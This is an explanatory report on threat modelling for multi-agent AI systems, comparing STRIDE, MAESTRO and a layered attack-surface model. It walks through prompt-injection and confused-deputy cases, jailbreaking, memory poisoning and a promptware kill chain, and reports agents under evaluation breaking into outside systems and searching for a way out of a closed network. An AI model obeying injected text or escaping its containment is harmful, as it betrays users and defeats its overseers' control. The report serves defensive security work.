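# Threat modelling for multi-agent AI systems and where human approval should be required

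## What a threat model is and how AI agents work together

Threat modelling means studying a system's design to find out how someone could attack it and what to do about it. The resulting threat model is a structured account of the system's parts, what could attack them and which safeguards apply. Engineers developed the practice for conventional software, where a programmer decides in advance how the program will treat each kind of input.

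An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which means much less is settled beforehand. It might send an email or change a database record. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass tasks, messages or data to one another. An attacker who misleads one agent may reach the others through it, possibly before anyone notices. Security agencies therefore recommend human approval for some actions, meaning that a person explicitly consents to each one before the agent carries it out.

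### The parts of an agent

In an agent that handles a company's purchasing, for example, the model is the component that receives text and produces text, including the text that names the next action. The model cannot act on its own; ordinary software carries out the actions it names. The agent's instructions come partly from the developer (which suppliers to use, what budget to respect) and partly from whoever makes the current request. Memory holds what the agent keeps from earlier steps or sessions, such as a supplier's delivery record. The tools are the programs the agent can call, such as a web search, an email account and the payment system, and the credentials are the keys or tokens that make those programs accept its calls. Everything else that reaches the model, such as a supplier's web page or an attached quotation, is outside data.

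This inventory is close to the one in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a 2026 guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies count every component as another way in for an attacker. They also point out that agents receive loosely specified goals and work out the steps themselves, which can go wrong even without an attacker. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require a restart.

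In many multi-agent systems, an orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides a task among other agents. To renew a printer contract, for example, the orchestrator might have one agent collect quotations from the web, a second compare them with the existing contract and a third place the order. Each agent returns its result, and the orchestrator decides what happens next. This improves security because the agent that browses the web does not need to hold the credentials for the bank account. However, the agent that places the order may see only other agents' summary of a web page, so it has little chance of detecting that the page was false. Some agents can also create sub-agents, so the system's components can change while it is running.

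Agents often connect through two standard protocols. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, connects agents to tools and data sources, while Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets independent agents send one another tasks and messages. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) describes a typical Agent2Agent exchange. The requesting agent first fetches the other agent's "agent card", a public file that lists its skills, its address and how to authenticate to it. The requester then sends a message with a unique task number, and the receiving side either streams progress reports or returns the finished work. If the receiving agent needs more information, the requester supplies it under the same number. Because the card is a self-description, it can be forged, and the paper includes this among the threats. For example, an attacker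 could set up a server whose card carries a trusted company's name.

### The four questions

In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners define threat modelling as the analysis of representations of a system, with the aim of bringing out security and privacy concerns. "Representations" matters here. The team studies a drawing or a description, and a connection that nobody drew is a connection that nobody will examine. The group then sets out four questions:

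1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good enough job?

Adam Shostack, a member of the group, developed the questions between 2006 and 2014, much of that time while working on security at Microsoft. *Who Are "We"?* (Shostack, 2025) describes them as the basis of the industry's consensus methods. Shostack is assessing his own work there, but the manifesto suggests that other practitioners have adopted the questions.

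Teams usually answer the opening question with a data flow diagram, which shows where data is stored, which programs handle it and where it travels. Sources disagree about how much of the system to draw. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, advises a team to concentrate on the part it is changing now, because changes there take little effort and are within the team's power. He concedes that some practitioners worry about threats that appear only in the whole system, but replies that as the view widens, a smaller share of the findings can be acted on. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners take the opposite view for agents. They argue that risks often arise from interactions between components, so analysing each component separately is insufficient. For a multi-agent system the agencies seem to be right, at least about the diagram.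 The team that owns the purchasing agent may be able to fix only that agent, but it still needs to know which other agents act on that agent's output.

"What can go wrong?" is deliberately broad so that people without security training can answer it. Specialists add checklists and attack models to make their answers more complete. Answers to the next question can go beyond technical fixes. Shostack lists reducing a risk, eliminating it, accepting it and transferring it to someone else. For the purchasing agent, requiring human approval of payments would reduce the risk, while removing the payment tool would eliminate it but make the agent less useful.

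The wording of the last question varies. Shostack asks whether the team did "a good job", by which he means both effective and efficient work. The manifesto group wrote "good enough" with beginners in mind, but Shostack complains that nobody can easily say what good enough would be. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues had already conceded in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article on Microsoft's method, that the field had no well-established way to measure a threat model's quality.

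### Trust boundaries and least privilege

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts that should not fully trust each other. Hernan and colleagues give the example of a company whose sales staff send accounting files from their laptops to a central server. Their first diagram shows the company's accounting program on each laptop. Their improved diagram replaces everything on the laptop side with an outside party, because an attacker who connects to the server does not have to use the company's program. The boundary therefore runs between laptop and server, and the server has to check whatever it receives. In the purchasing system, a similar boundary separates a supplier's email from the agent that processes it. Another may separate two agents if one handles material from strangers and the other can spend money.

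Hernan and colleagues recommend putting most of the effort into exposed connections and some into internal ones, where data never crosses a boundary. They remark that a strict theorist would ignore the internal connections, while a practitioner would answer that anything can fail.

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see all meeting data when it needs only the meetings of the person who is asking. An attacker who takes control of the bot can then see all of that data too. The agencies also want the system to check an agent's permissions at each request, because if it checks them only at start-up, an attacker can later exploit a permission that is no longer valid.

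### STRIDE and its limits

In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) drew up STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, for Microsoft's product teams. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team breaks the system into components, considers the relevant threats to each, adds safeguards and repeats the process until it can accept the remaining threats.

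Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, considers STRIDE a good start that needs substantial additions for agents. He argues that it omits attacks on machine learning itself, such as the poisoning of training data, is poorly suited to software that makes its own, partly unpredictable decisions, and does not explicitly consider how several agents affect one another. Huang has an interest in this conclusion because he is introducing an alternative, the seven-layer framework MAESTRO.

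The objections are not equally strong. Poisoned training data fits fairly well under tampering, although a team with no knowledge of machine learning might never think to look for it. Unpredictable behaviour is a stronger objection, because all six categories describe security failures and an agent can do damage by simply misreading its task. The complaint about interactions is the most persuasive, partly because a multi-agent system consists largely of connections between components, and partly because STRIDE's proponents had already conceded its main point. Hernan and colleagues wrote in 2006 that they could not show that components which resist a threat individually will still resist it in combination, and that threats often appear only when systems are joined together.

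### Where attack stages come from

STRIDE sorts threats by kind but gives little help with the order in which an attacker works, so security teams use models of attack stages for that. The best known began at the defence company Lockheed Martin, where Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted the "kill chain" from American military targeting doctrine. The military chain has six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. In the adapted version, the intruder has to complete the chain and the defender tries to break it.

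Their chain has seven phases. The intruder researches a target, builds a weapon such as a document with hidden malicious code, and delivers it, often as an email attachment. The code runs by exploiting a software flaw or fooling the user, then installs a program that gives the intruder lasting access. That program contacts a server the intruder controls. The intruder pursues the real objective, usually to steal data, only after these six phases.

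This view helps defenders because blocking any one phase stops the attempt. Hutchins and colleagues had in mind patient, well-funded groups that attack repeatedly and have to reuse tools to keep their costs down. Even a previously unknown flaw is of little use to such a group if defenders already recognise the group's delivery method or control server. The argument assumes that the intruder has to pass through every phase, so anyone applying the chain to a different kind of system should first check that this holds.

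MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, took a less sequential approach. Its researchers were staging mock intrusions on a closely monitored part of their own network and wanted a common vocabulary for what real attackers do. According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), they built a first model in 2013 and published it in 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, and a technique is the way of doing it. The tactics have no fixed order, and a single intrusion may not include all of them, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. By the October update listed in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the version for company networks had grown to 15 tactics and 227 techniques, including new entries on AI. Strom and colleagues warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist, because covering every technique is unrealistic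 and many of the actions it records, such as looking up a computer's network settings, are also everyday administration.

Four of the tactics recur in work on agents. Researchers have since redefined attack stages for language models, but on ordinary networks the four have the following meanings. Reconnaissance, as MITRE defines it, means gathering information to plan later operations, for example by collecting staff email addresses or scanning for outdated software. Privilege escalation means gaining higher-level permissions. MITRE explains that attackers can often enter a network with an ordinary account but need greater permissions to achieve their aim, so they look for misconfigurations and software flaws that will supply them. Persistence means keeping access through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. MITRE's *Persistence* gives the example of adding code that runs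 when the machine starts. Lateral movement means moving from one system to others on the network. MITRE notes that intruders can do this without special software, either by logging in with legitimate credentials, which may be harder to notice, or by sending deceptive emails to colleagues from an account they have already taken over.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a phishing email with hidden instructions that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software. The attacker needs only a way to get text to the model, not a password or a flaw in the program code. Web search results and the output of a compromised tool can also carry such instructions.

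A model receives its instructions and outside data together as text, so it may treat a sentence in a stranger's email as a command. The trust boundary between the developer's instructions and that email is therefore much weaker inside the model than it looks on the diagram. The agencies recommend filtering suspicious content and setting a clear hierarchy of instructions. They describe input controls as only a partial remedy and advise using several overlapping safeguards so that the system doesn't depend on any single one.

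A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights misuses to do what they could not do themselves. The agencies illustrate it with an invented purchasing agent that has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions, which delays detection.

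Prompt injection and the confused deputy problem often occur together, but the first concerns where an instruction came from and the second concerns whose authority carries it out. In another of the agencies' invented cases, an employee outside the privileged IT group openly asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it and nobody has made it check the employee's. A filter for hidden instructions might well let this request through, whereas least privilege would have stopped the deletion. The pattern also occurs outside AI. In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg listed servers that perform privileged operations for unauthorised users under elevation of privilege. An agent makes this misuse easier because an ordinary request can replace a technical exploit.

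### Approval, monitoring and review

People can intervene before an agent acts, while it is working or after it has finished. The phrase "human in the loop" tends to blur these together. For example, a guide from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners uses it as a heading for supervision, approval and review, though elsewhere the guide distinguishes between mandatory approval of decisions, live monitoring with the power to interrupt, and auditing once the task is complete.

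Suppose the purchasing agent is about to pay a fraudulent invoice. If approval is required, the agent cannot pay until a named person consents, so the payment is not made if that person refuses or does not answer. If the agent is only monitored, it pays without anyone consenting to that payment, while a person or program watches its activity and can halt it. Monitoring may prevent a second fraudulent payment, and the first if the watcher is quick, but the agencies caution that agents can work faster than people can follow.

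Review examines records of what has already happened. It can reveal the fraud, help establish how it came about and lead to better controls, but it can recover the money only if the payment is reversible, which is why the agencies pair auditing with reversibility. Review also depends on accurate, usable records. The agencies observe that agents' logs can be very long and repetitive, and they advise keeping agents in environments where they cannot write to the logs.

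## Dividing an agent system into layers

The data flow diagram of a multi-agent system can have dozens of boxes, and a team with no fixed order for reviewing them will tend to spend its time on the parts it knows best. Dividing the system into layers gives the team an order to follow. A layer is a group of components with a similar function, which the team analyses together.

Two published schemes divide agent systems in this way. The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance published MAESTRO in February 2025 and a second version in June 2026. Between those releases, Chu (2026) proposed the Layered Attack Surface Model in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. Chu's model and the first version of MAESTRO both have seven layers, but the two sets differ. Layer 3, for example, is agent frameworks in MAESTRO and memory in Chu's model, so a team that uses both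 should refer to layers by name.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. Huang numbers its layers from the model upwards and lists threats for each.

| Layer | What belongs to it | A typical threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model or other AI model at an agent's core | An attacker plants a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour |
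| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and the software that prepares and retrieves data for agents | An attacker inserts false documents into a store that an agent searches |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkits that developers use to build agents | Malicious code arrives in a library that the framework depends on |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The cloud services or company servers on which agents run | An attacker tampers with a packaged copy of the software before it goes live |
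| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, performance tracking and the detection of unusual behaviour | An attacker feeds false data to the monitoring system to hide an incident |
| 6. Security and compliance | Security controls and legal requirements for all the other layers | An attacker takes over an AI agent that does security work and disables protections |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Business applications, their users, and the marketplaces and registries where agents find one another | A hostile agent poses as a legitimate one |

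In the purchasing system, the language model belongs to layer 1 and the suppliers' delivery records to layer 2. The software that turns the model's output into tool calls is in layer 3, the company's servers are in layer 4 and the activity logs are in layer 5. Suppliers' own agents are in layer 7. A rule that a manager must approve large payments belongs to layer 6. Huang (2026), in *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents*, draws layer 6 as a vertical band through the other six and explains that security is a property that either holds at every layer or does not hold, rather than a layer that data passes through.

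The layers' threat lists are uneven and have gaps. Layer 7 has thirteen threats, ranging from fake reviews to the misuse of an agent's tools, while no other layer has more than seven. Every threat in layer 6 concerns AI agents that do security work, so a team looking there for weaknesses in an ordinary permission check will find none. None of the seven lists includes prompt injection, one of the best-known attacks on agents, so a team that worked from the lists alone could overlook it. Huang mentions it only afterwards, in a set of common system designs, as a threat to conversational agents.

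The same set of designs also covers which agent gives orders to which, a question the layers leave out. Huang's example for a hierarchy is an attacker who takes over a higher-level agent and uses it to control its subordinates. Where agents work together without a hierarchy, the attacker might intercept their messages or invent a false identity. A threat model for any system with an orchestrator probably needs the hierarchical example as well as the layers.

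### Working through the method

The method has six steps. The team first sorts the system's components into the layers and records what each agent can do, what its goals are and which other agents it deals with. It then goes through each layer's threat list, adapting it to its own system, and looks separately for threats that arise between layers. Next, it rates every threat by likelihood and impact and plans safeguards for the most serious ones. In the last step, the team puts those safeguards in place, keeps watching for new threats and updates the threat model as the system changes.

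*AAGATE* (2025) sorts the components of a real product, a platform for governing AI agents, into layers. The paper places a locally hosted server running an open model in the foundation layer because the platform's planning and compliance agents send their questions to it. The server is easy to place because it has one function, but threats can be harder to place than components.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, needed explicit rules for assigning threats to layers. It assigns a threat to the foundation layer (layer 1) only if the threat depends on how the model behaves. If an attacker alters a tool's description, the threat goes to the ecosystem layer (layer 7), the framework layer or the data layer, depending on what the alteration affects. An attack that exploits the model's response to poisoned text therefore belongs to layer 1, while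 one that changes a tool's published description belongs to layer 7, although both may work by putting misleading text in front of a model. Another team could reasonably have chosen different rules. This matters little within a single threat model, but a company that wants to compare threat models from several teams needs to write down its sorting rules.

Incidents that affect the same layers can have different causes and need very different remedies, so even a correct list of affected layers is not enough to identify the cause. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under evaluation had broken into other organisations' systems. Huang finds that both sets of incidents involved all seven layers, but he traces Anthropic's mainly to a network connection that somebody had left open while the prompt stated that the model had no internet access. He traces OpenAI's mainly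 to models that deliberately searched for a way out of a closed network. He thinks checking the network before each run would have prevented Anthropic's incidents but only contained OpenAI's.

### What version 2 changes

The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026) has ten layers instead of seven and groups them into three domains. The grouping comes from the Alliance's reference architecture, *AI Agents* (2026), which was released on the same day. Layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge. Layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution, and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability.

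Governance, safety, monitoring and identity management now span the system, whereas version 1 had a single vertical layer for security and compliance. Together they enforce what the Alliance calls a "Trust Control Plane". In networking, a control plane decides how traffic should move, and a separate part moves it. Applied to agents, the term suggests that a central part of the system decides what each agent may do, rather than leaving agents to decide for themselves.

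The Alliance made the change because a compromised agent resembles a hostile insider with valid credentials and direct access to working systems, and it acts at machine speed. A check at the edge of the system does little to stop an attacker who is already inside with a valid login, which is why it makes sense to check identity and behaviour everywhere. The July incidents support the same conclusion. Huang argues that both companies had good reason to remove the safeguards that suppress hacking behaviour, since they wanted to measure it, but were wrong to give up live monitoring at the same time. Monitoring of every layer might have stopped a run even though another layer had failed.

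The Alliance released version 2 for open peer review, but its public summary does not name the ten layers individually, and the page for the reference architecture marks the document as unavailable. It is therefore unclear whether the cross-cutting parts are layers 8 to 10 described differently or additions to them. Huang himself was still using the seven layers in August 2026, about two months after the release, so both versions will probably remain in use for some time.

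### Sorting by component and by time

Chu's model has a stricter criterion for what counts as a layer. Two parts of a system belong to separate layers only if a check at one cannot detect an attack on the other without extra instrumentation, and if the controls that work at one are unsuitable for the other. The resulting layers correspond to things that an agent system takes for granted:

1. Foundation: the system relies on the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and on its safety training.
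2. Cognitive: the agent treats its own reasoning and plans as correct.
3. Memory: the agent treats whatever it retrieves from storage as reliable.
4. Tool execution: the agent treats the output of its tools as fact.
5. Multi-agent coordination: the agent trusts messages from other agents according to their role or rank.
6. Ecosystem: the system treats installed tools, software packages and models as harmless.
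7. Governance: the people in charge assume that the logs faithfully reflect what the agent was trying to do.

MAESTRO's layers are closer to an inventory of equipment, and Chu's to a list of assumptions that an attacker could exploit. For example, Chu's foundation and cognitive layers run on the same weights, so an inventory would count them as one. Chu separates them because an attacker can either tamper with the weights or feed a false premise into an otherwise sound model, and checking the weights will not reveal the false premise.

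Most catalogues sort attacks by type, such as prompt injection or poisoning. Chu objects that designers cannot tell from an attack's type where to put a control. "Adversarial input", for example, can mean a string of characters computed to make the model misbehave, or a false document that enters an agent's memory. Developers can train the model to resist the string, but they need controls on memory to deal with the document.

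Chu supports this with five documented attacks, labelled according to a widely used list of language-model risks from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Two of them share the label "insecure plugin design". In the first, a compromised email tool secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker. In the second, a coding assistant ran commands hidden in project files. Chu assigns the first to the ecosystem layer, where the remedy is to verify a tool before the agent loads it, and the second to the tool execution layer, where the remedy is to isolate what the tools return. Some of the OWASP labels are Chu's own interpretation, and the survey's text classifies one attack as prompt injection while its table lists it under training data poisoning. The argument still holds, because one pair of attacks with the same label but different remedies is enough to support it.

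Chu then sorts attacks by how much time passes between the planting of the harmful content and the harm. There are four classes:

- Instantaneous: the content arrives and does its damage within a single run of the model. Most existing defences are for this class.
- Session-persistent: the content stays active over several exchanges and takes effect before the session ends, so monitoring of the whole session can detect it.
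- Cross-session: the agent saves the content in memory and acts on it in a later session. Detection requires an audit of memory across sessions.
- Not tied to sessions: in the dormant form, an attacker has built a trigger into the model's weights, and it may lie unused for thousands of sessions. In the drifting form there is no planted content at all, and the agent's behaviour shifts gradually as one-sided experience accumulates.

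Attack type and time class are independent. A hidden instruction in an email is an instantaneous attack if the agent obeys it immediately, but a cross-session attack if the agent saves it for later.

Chu illustrates the cross-session class with an invented customer support agent that has a long-term memory. A customer reports a missing refund and attaches a receipt with tiny text telling the agent to remember to approve this customer's larger refunds without checking them. The agent handles the complaint normally and saves the instruction along with its summary. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, it retrieves the entry as background and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. The logs of the two sessions show only an ordinary complaint and an ordinary refund.

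A team that classified this as prompt injection would probably put a filter on incoming documents. If the filter missed the receipt, nothing afterwards would look wrong. A team that sorted by component and time would ask how the agent decides what to save, whether each memory entry records its source, and who compares sessions. Chu goes somewhat too far in writing that neither session contains evidence of the attack. The saved instruction was in the memory store from the first day, and anyone who examined what the agent wrote there could have read it.

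### A theorem about controls in separate layers

Chu also offers a theorem, which is that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Suppose *i* and *j* are two different layers, *d* is a control at layer *i*, and *a* is an attack at layer *j*. Then

Pr(*d* raises an alert under *a*) = Pr(*d* raises an alert under no attack).

For instance, if a filter on tool output gives a false alarm in 2% of sessions, it will also give an alarm in 2% of sessions where somebody is attacking the memory, so its alarms carry no information about the attack.

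The result depends on three assumptions. The layers' data must be disjoint, so no data belongs to more than one layer. The control must be "pure", meaning its alerts depend only on data from its own layer. The attack must be "localised", meaning it does not change the statistical distribution of data at any other layer. An attack at one layer therefore leaves the data read by a control at another layer statistically unchanged, so the distribution of that control's alerts is unchanged too.

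Chu concludes that a sensible attacker will attack whichever layer has no control, so a system needs controls at every layer. Chu lists cases that the theorem does not cover, including controls that read several layers, attacks that span layers, and changes at one layer that influence another through the agent, as when safety training alters how an agent reasons.

### Whether the theorem holds for real systems

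The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, because a control cannot detect an attack that changes nothing the control reads. In the main text of the survey, Chu tries to derive this assumption from the separation of the layers, arguing that harmful content placed in only one kind of data produces no observable change in another. But separating the layers does not guarantee this, since a memory entry can lead to a refund even though the two are different kinds of data. The appendix fixes the argument by defining a localised attack as one that causes no change elsewhere, which makes the theorem valid, but only for a much smaller class of attacks.

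Few damaging attacks stay in that class to the end. An agent does most of its damage through tools, so by the time harm occurs, something has usually changed at the tool layer. The $2,000 refund is a tool call, and a program that compared every refund with the original order could catch it without reading the agent's memory. Chu extends the example with a remark from an outside billing system, which reaches the agent through a tool and leads to the harmful memory entry. Chu concedes that the memory and tool layers are "not orthogonal".

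Controls can also do more than detect attacks. Chu's main text extends the claim to controls that block attacks, but the formal theorem covers only alerts. A spending limit on the payment tool stops an excessive payment without detecting the attack, whichever layer the attack started in. Chu relies on the same fact elsewhere in the survey, noting that an agent's tool permissions limit the harm a manipulated model can do.

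The layers are least separate around the model. Chu mostly defines the foundation layer's data as trained weights, but when discussing filters also includes the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes. Anything an agent retrieves from memory or receives from a tool reaches the model as tokens. Under the wider definition, a harmful sentence in a web page therefore belongs to two layers, and the first assumption fails as well.

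Researchers already use this overlap. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) examines detectors that read a model's internal activity, such as its attention weights, to recognise prompt injections in outside content, using 2,000 attacks for each model. A system could block flagged content before the model replies or calls a tool. These detectors sit at the foundation layer but look for attacks that arrive through tools or documents. They need full access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model cannot install one itself.

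*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) provides more direct evidence from tests of three agent programs with five models each. A gateway recorded all traffic between agent and model, so Han could see where each attack ended: the model declined to carry out the malicious part, the model started and then stopped by itself, the agent software blocked the attempt, or the attack succeeded. A success rate alone would have combined the first three outcomes, so a team could not have told which layer had protected it. Han then varied whether the agent software labelled incoming content with its source and trustworthiness. Models were markedly better at recognising malicious material when content from other agents, tools and memory was labelled.

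A control at the point of entry thus changed the outcome at the model. This suggests that the theorem leaves out much of what happens in a working agent. It does not refute the theorem, because the control was a label rather than an alarm and the attacks were not confined to one layer. Han chose the attacks to produce a range of outcomes, so the results do not show how often such attacks succeed in practice, but the effect of the labels does not depend on that rate.

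The theorem applies best to dormant triggers. Until the trigger appears, a tampered model behaves normally and its tool calls and logs show nothing unusual, so better logging will not help at that stage. For other attacks, the theorem is more useful as a reason to ask what data each control reads and whether the attack would change that data before the harm is done. For the support agent, the answer should be no if an auditor reads only the refund log, but could be yes if the auditor also compares refunds with orders.

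### Choosing between the schemes

| | MAESTRO, version 1 | MAESTRO, version 2 | Layered Attack Surface Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Seven layers, one of which runs through the others | Ten layers in three domains, with cross-cutting functions | Seven layers crossed with four time classes |
| What separates the layers | Function in the system | Function, grouped by domain | What the system takes for granted, and which controls work there |
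| Agent memory | Part of data operations | Not specified in the public summary | A layer of its own |
| Servers and cloud services | A layer of their own | Part of the first domain | Part of the ecosystem layer |
| Procedure for a team | Six steps | Not described in the public summary | None, but sets of defences for seven kinds of attack |
| Easier to see | Neglected equipment, such as servers and monitoring tools | Controls that have to apply everywhere, such as identity checks | Delayed attacks, and controls that read the wrong data |
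| Harder to see | The delay between an attack and its harm | Too early to tell | Ordinary faults in servers and networks |

Some systems need none of these schemes. A community playbook titled *MAESTRO* describes the framework as excessive for a program that only sends a request to a language model and has no tools, memory or autonomy. STRIDE and a simple diagram are usually enough for such a program.

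Version 1 of MAESTRO is the most practical starting point for a team that has to assess a multi-agent system now. It has a published procedure, and other teams have applied it to agent protocols, so there are worked examples to copy. Its layers also roughly match how companies divide responsibility for data, servers and monitoring, which makes the resulting work easier to assign. The team should note which version it used, because it will have to renumber everything if it later moves to version 2.

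Chu's model is the better choice where agents keep long-term memories or where the main decision is which detectors to buy. However, it is newer, and its single author sorted the surveyed attacks without checking whether a second person would sort them the same way. Chu's rules for sorting research papers also work as questions that a team could use to settle arguments about where a threat belongs. Does the harmful content arrive in the result of a tool call? Does the agent write something down that takes effect only when it reads it later? Would the attack still make sense with a single agent? Did somebody install the harmful part before the agent started running? These questions are more specific than anything in MAESTRO's article.

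The schemes can also be combined, which seems best for the purchasing system. The team would use MAESTRO's layers for the inventory and then add Chu's time class to each threat. Most threats will be instantaneous or last one session. The team's existing monitoring is most likely to miss the few that last longer, such as a false note in a supplier's record.

Neither scheme makes STRIDE obsolete. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), which describes an automated system for tracking threats to the Model Context Protocol, says that STRIDE's six categories remain useful for classification and criticises MAESTRO for working only at the design stage, without automated detection. The makers of a code scanner have since added MAESTRO's layers to an extended form of STRIDE, as they describe in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*. The original scanner could flag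 a database query as open to manipulation, but it did not show that the query's contents came from a model's tool call, and before that from user input that had crossed three trust boundaries without a check. The makers are describing their own product, but the example is fair. STRIDE identified the weakness correctly, but the team still needed to trace the input's path through the system to know where to add the missing check.

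## Placing the stages of an attack on the system's components

To see how an attacker would get from a supplier's email to the company's bank account, a team has to follow the attack in order and identify what the attacker gains at each stage and which component makes that possible. This path is hard to see in a list of threats sorted by layer.

Three published schemes provide attack stages that a team can match to a system's components. The promptware kill chain divides an attack on a language-model application into seven stages. An analysis of the agent program OpenClaw maps ten parts of the system against six stages. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has sixteen tactics for attacks on AI in general. The schemes share several terms but define some of them differently, so a team that mixes schemes could easily put a safeguard at the wrong component.

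### The seven stages of promptware

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) use the word "promptware" because they think "prompt injection" has become a label for almost any attack on a language-model application. They define promptware as text, an image or audio that manipulates a language model while it is running and so misuses the permissions and functions of the application around it. An attack that exploits a memory error in the application's code does not count, even if the damage is the same.

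The table applies Brodt and colleagues' seven stages to the purchasing system. The last column shows how many of the 36 attacks they list included each stage.

| Stage | What the attacker gains | Component in the purchasing system | Does an attack need it? | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial access | Instructions in the text that the model processes | Inbox, web search or attached quotation, then the model's input | Yes | 36 |
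| 2. Privilege escalation | Compliance with a request the model would otherwise refuse | The model | Only if the model would refuse | 33 |
| 3. Reconnaissance | Knowledge of the files, tools and agents within reach | The model and whatever it can see of the system | No | 1 |
| 4. Persistence | Instructions that take effect again later | Stored emails, supplier records or the agent's long-term memory | Only for command and control | 17 |
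| 5. Command and control | A way to keep sending new instructions | A tool that fetches content from the internet | No, and it depends on persistence | 2 |
| 6. Lateral movement | Influence over other agents, applications or users | The orchestrator, shared records and outgoing messages | No | 11 |
| 7. Actions on objective | The result the attacker wanted, such as money or data | Tools and credentials | Yes | 36 |

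Initial access begins when the attacker plants the instructions and ends when the application places them in the model's context, which is all the text the model processes at one time. The stage therefore crosses the trust boundary between outside data and the model. If the instructions are for a task the model performs routinely, such as updating a supplier's contact details, they contain nothing that would make the model refuse, and the attack can go straight to the final stage.

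Persistence can depend on either of two components. An attacker may leave instructions in a store that the agent searches, such as old emails, where they have no effect until a search retrieves them. The instructions may instead end up in the agent's long-term memory, which the application adds to every later conversation. Brodt and colleagues consider this the stronger form because it does not rely on a search. Checking what the agent retrieves would help with the emails, but the memory requires checking what the agent saves.

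Command and control requires that the attacker already have persistence and that the application fetch content from the internet that the attacker can change. A team can prevent this stage by removing either condition. The attack may still succeed, but the attacker then has to decide its course in advance. The count in the table is low partly because Brodt and colleagues leave out several other cases, in which researchers used an agent to install ordinary malware and then controlled the computer through that malware instead of the language model.

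The damage in the final stage depends on the application's tools and permissions. Data theft was the most common outcome. If an agent can run code, the consequences may be much wider, because the attacker can use the agent to start a conventional attack on the company's network, and that attack has its own kill chain.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), an essay by the same four researchers, describes a demonstration against Google Assistant. The instructions entered through a calendar invitation and stayed in the user's calendar, which gave the attack persistence. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened Zoom and secretly streamed video of the user. The attack passed through outside data, the model, a data store and a second application before it reached the camera. It did not include reconnaissance or command and control.

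The same case shows that the boundaries between stages can be uncertain. Brodt and colleagues describe the method that got the assistant to act on the instructions as a way around a safeguard, and they discuss it under initial access, but their list of incidents puts it under privilege escalation.

### Two familiar terms with new meanings

In attacks on ordinary networks, reconnaissance comes before entry, but in the promptware chain it is the third stage, and the model does it for the attacker. The planted instructions get the model to examine its surroundings, such as which files it can open and which other agents it can call. Schneier and colleagues point out that this relies entirely on the model's ability to reason about its context.

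An attacker might need this because instructions on a public web page can reach an application whose design the attacker does not know. It seems to be rare in practice, since only one of the 36 attacks included it. Brodt and colleagues explain that most attackers write their instructions for one application and plan the later steps in advance. These attackers must have already learned about the application, so reconnaissance in the older sense probably preceded most of the 36 attacks without appearing in the count. Publishing details of a company's agents can therefore still do harm, despite the low count. The public agent cards of the Agent2Agent protocol, for example, are useful to an attacker well before entry.

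The change in the meaning of privilege escalation is more likely to cause practical errors. MITRE uses the term to mean gaining higher-level permissions. Brodt and colleagues use it for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its training or instructions would otherwise lead it to refuse. They acknowledge that nothing here corresponds to conventional user accounts. Jailbreaking changes the model's "willingness" to use abilities it already has.

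In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) objects that writers use "prompt injection" to mean both overcoming a model's refusals and steering an agent to misuse permissions it already has. In the second case, as in the confused deputy problem, there may be no refusal to overcome. McHugh, who works for the AI security company Preamble, recommends recording which of the two occurred. MITRE's definition gives the phrase a third meaning.

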